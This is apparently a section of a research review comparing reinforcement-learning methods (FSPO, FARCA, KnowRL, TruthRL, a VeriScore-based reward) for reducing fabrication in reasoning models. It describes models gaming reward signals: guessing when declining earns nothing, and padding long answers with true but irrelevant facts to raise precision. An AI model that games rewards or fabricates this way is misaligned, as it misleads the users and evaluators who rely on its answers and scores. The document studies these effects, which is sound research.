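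The table also doesn't isolate the effect of checking sentences, because the models were trained with RL on factual questions at the same time. To isolate it, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mixture with plain GRPO, and again with the sentence scores in the reward but no reversal of signs. FSPO outperformed both of these versions on HaluEval and MATH-500. They published this comparison only as training curves, and not for TruthfulQA or HalluQA. FSPO's reasoning also had a higher factuality score than GRPO's at a similar length, as expected, since FSPO trains the model to raise that score.

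### Mathematics alone and mathematics with factual questions

In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison most needed to test Li and Ng's theory. They trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models with plain GRPO, once on the 8,523 mathematics problems alone and once with 2,000 factual questions added. They also reran FSPO and tested their own method, FARCA. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

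| Training | TruthfulQA (%) | HalluQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | SimpleQA (F-score, %) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 16.4 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 18.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, mathematics and factual questions | 42.6 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 2.5 | 53.2 |
| FSPO | 35.5 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 1.6 | 36.2 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 3.6 | 63.2 |

RL on mathematics alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 12.3 points, or about six standard errors. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Its score fell from 22.9% to 14.2% after training on mathematics alone and rose to 35.6% when training included factual questions.

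This is good evidence that RL on mathematics can make a small model less truthful, and evidence against Li and Ng's theory that the right-or-wrong reward itself is the cause. Both GRPO runs used such a reward, but adding 2,000 factual questions turned a large loss into a large gain, so the subject of the questions mattered more than the form of the reward.

The scores don't show how much of the loss was fabrication. All the HaluEval scores are far below chance, so unusable answers probably account for many of the failures. On TruthfulQA, a model also loses points when it stops declining questions, and Shi, Zhao and Song had already found that RL on mathematics makes models less likely to decline.

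A drop in refusals is a less likely explanation for the lower SimpleQA scores. If a model gives $c$ correct answers to $N$ questions and attempts $a$ of them, its F-score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a}.$$

If Qwen fell from 1.33% to 0.79% only because it attempted more questions, it must have declined at least 81% of them before training. For Llama's fall from 1.28% to 0.67%, the figure is 95%. More likely, both models gave fewer correct answers after training, though they gave so few to begin with that the loss may be only a few dozen questions.

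Huan and colleagues found the opposite on HaluEval, where RL on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by 5 points. Their model was much larger, and as a base model it had less training in caution and answer format to lose than an instruct model has.

FARCA aims to check facts more precisely than FSPO. One sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, so FARCA checks each claim separately and adjusts only the words that state it. It also removes the most relevant sentence of evidence and checks the claim again. If the verdict hardly changes, the verifier probably wasn't relying on that evidence, so FARCA gives the verdict less weight.

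These refinements raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score by only 2.8 points, about one standard error, over plain GRPO on the same mixture. Adding the factual questions had raised it by 24.5 points over training on mathematics alone. FARCA's 10-point lead on MATH-500 is harder to explain, since both runs used ordinary GRPO on the mathematics problems. The two runs may have differed in other ways.

FSPO did worse than plain GRPO on the same mixture in seven of eight comparisons on the four factual tests. This contradicts Li and Ng's result, but the rerun may not have reproduced their method well. In the rerun, FSPO raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by only 4 points, whereas Li and Ng's own runs raised their models' scores by 23 to 40.

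### Rewarding refusals

FSPO gives no credit for declining to answer a question that has an answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave such credit to models that already reason. Their reward has three parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the response follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't.
- **Answer:** +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
- **Supported claims:** the share of the factual claims in the chain of thought that Wikipedia supports, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims and checks them.

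If the other two parts are equal, a model with probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ for answering and 1 for declining. Answering therefore gives a higher average reward only when $p$ is above two thirds.

Ren and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview on factual questions, then tested both on 300 SimpleQA questions. The Skywork model had undergone RL for reasoning before this training.

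| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.7 → 1.7 | 78.0 → 57.7 | 20.3 → 40.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | 2.3 → 2.0 | 76.3 → 60.3 | 21.3 → 37.7 |

After training, the distilled model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and declined 61 more questions. Its number of correct answers stayed at five, so the training reduced fabrication without improving recall. In a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, wrong answers fell from 83.0% to 68.3%.

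These results don't establish Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because a model that declined at random would have done almost as well. If the distilled model had declined 61 of its 239 attempted questions at random, it would have lost only one or two of its five correct answers. A test with easier questions, many of which the model can answer correctly, would show whether it declines the ones it would otherwise get wrong.

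The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which was zero in the main test. At 0.6, the distilled model was wrong on only 62.5% of the questions before any new training, and KnowRL lowered this to 48.3%.

Ren and colleagues also trained the distilled model with parts of the reward removed, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Parts of the reward | SimpleQA: wrong (%) | SimpleQA: declined (%) | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong (%) | Chinese SimpleQA: declined (%) |
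|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and supported claims | 80.7 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| All three, with −1 for declining | 78.7 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

The answer part of the reward, which includes the credit for declining, produced nearly all of the improvement. Rewarding supported claims without the answer part led to more wrong answers than rewarding format alone. Adding the reward for supported claims to the answer part made little difference on SimpleQA but raised wrong answers by 17 points on Chinese SimpleQA.

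When the reward for declining was the same as for a wrong answer, the benefit disappeared. The refusal rate rose early in training, then fell sharply as the model learned to guess. Because only the reward for declining changed, this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the incentive to guess affects fabrication.

### Tests with documents supplied

Gui and colleagues compared these methods on questions that came with documents, so the models didn't have to rely on memory. When a document needed to answer a question was missing, the correct response was "I don't know". The table gives averages over three sets of questions. A "needless refusal" means declining a question that the documents do answer. TruthRL, another group's method, gives different rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty.

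| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: correct / false / needless refusal (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: correct / false / needless refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 / 7.3 | 67.8 / 16.2 / 16.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 80.7 / 16.1 / 3.2 | 82.8 / 14.4 / 2.8 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 / 5.7 | 82.2 / 9.3 / 8.5 |
| FSPO | 73.0 / 11.8 / 15.2 | 66.0 / 18.3 / 15.7 |
| KnowRL | 78.7 / 17.7 / 3.6 | 75.8 / 20.1 / 4.1 |

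Plain GRPO reduced needless refusals in both models, as the theorem in *FaithRL* predicts, but it also reduced false answers. Both can fall when training makes a model much better at finding the answer and rewards it for declining questions that have none. TruthRL led to fewer false answers than plain GRPO and nearly the same number of correct ones. FSPO helped Llama mainly by making it decline more often, but it left Qwen with more false answers than before training.

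A right-or-wrong reward may still make the chain of thought less accurate. In Gui and colleagues' tests, plain GRPO didn't meaningfully raise the share of reasoning steps that the documents supported, which began at 51.4% in Qwen. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding only the outcome increased false statements in small models' reasoning. Yet with plain GRPO, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's final answers that were faithful to the supplied text rose from 66.2% to 77.3%.

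False reasoning can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues found cases where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered correctly after a false step, then used GPT-5.2 to write new questions based on that step. The distilled model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. The usual risk is lower, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that produced the most errors.

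### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

Long answers are harder to reward because they have no single right answer to check. Chen and colleagues at Meta used a faster version of VeriScore, which reduced the time to check a response from about two minutes to less than five seconds. For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu b.$$

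The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the third term, $b$ is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Chen and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten reasoned responses to each of 3,000 prompts and used the most precise ones for SFT. They then trained the model with GRPO on 4,000 more prompts. The table gives averages over their six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

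| Reward used in GRPO | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

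The main model, trained for precision and relevance, improved its precision from 45.0% to 68.1%. It made about half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, so the improvement didn't come just from writing less.

Simpler rewards were easy to exploit. A model can most easily raise precision by writing a short answer with a few safe facts, and after SFT alone the model's answers had only 17.5 supported claims. GRPO on precision alone didn't shorten them further, perhaps because the reward adds 1 to the denominator of precision. An answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5, while one with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98.

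The model could also add true statements that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The version rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed this problem.

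The effect of the detail term is uncertain. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to explain the differences between the versions with and without the term. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

The trained 8B model was more precise than DeepSeek-V3 on all six sets, including biographies, where it scored 47.1% and V3 scored 39.8%. Its biographies contained fewer supported facts, though (14.8 against 24.0), and it is very unlikely to contain more information about their subjects than a model over 80 times its size. It had probably learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong.

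Chen and colleagues used the same kind of check to reward the model and to test it, although different models ran the check each time. The trained model may therefore have learned to make claims that are easy to confirm with a web search. They also did not train a version with the same reward and no reasoning, so it is unclear whether the chain of thought helped.

### Implications for released models

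Reducing fabrication with a reward doesn't show what caused the fabrication. KnowRL reduced wrong answers in a distilled model that had never been trained with RL, so an outcome reward can't have been the direct cause of that model's errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact (2026)* adds that these methods mostly rely on outside evidence to detect false statements and reveal little about how the errors arise during reasoning.

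The experiment by Xie and colleagues is the best evidence here that RL on mathematics can itself cause harm, but it covers only two small instruct models. The result may not apply to R1, which also trained on factual questions, or to R1-Zero, which gained accuracy on SimpleQA. Researchers would need to train a large base model with and without factual questions, and count its right answers, wrong answers and refusals, to find out whether mathematics rewards caused fabrication in models like these.
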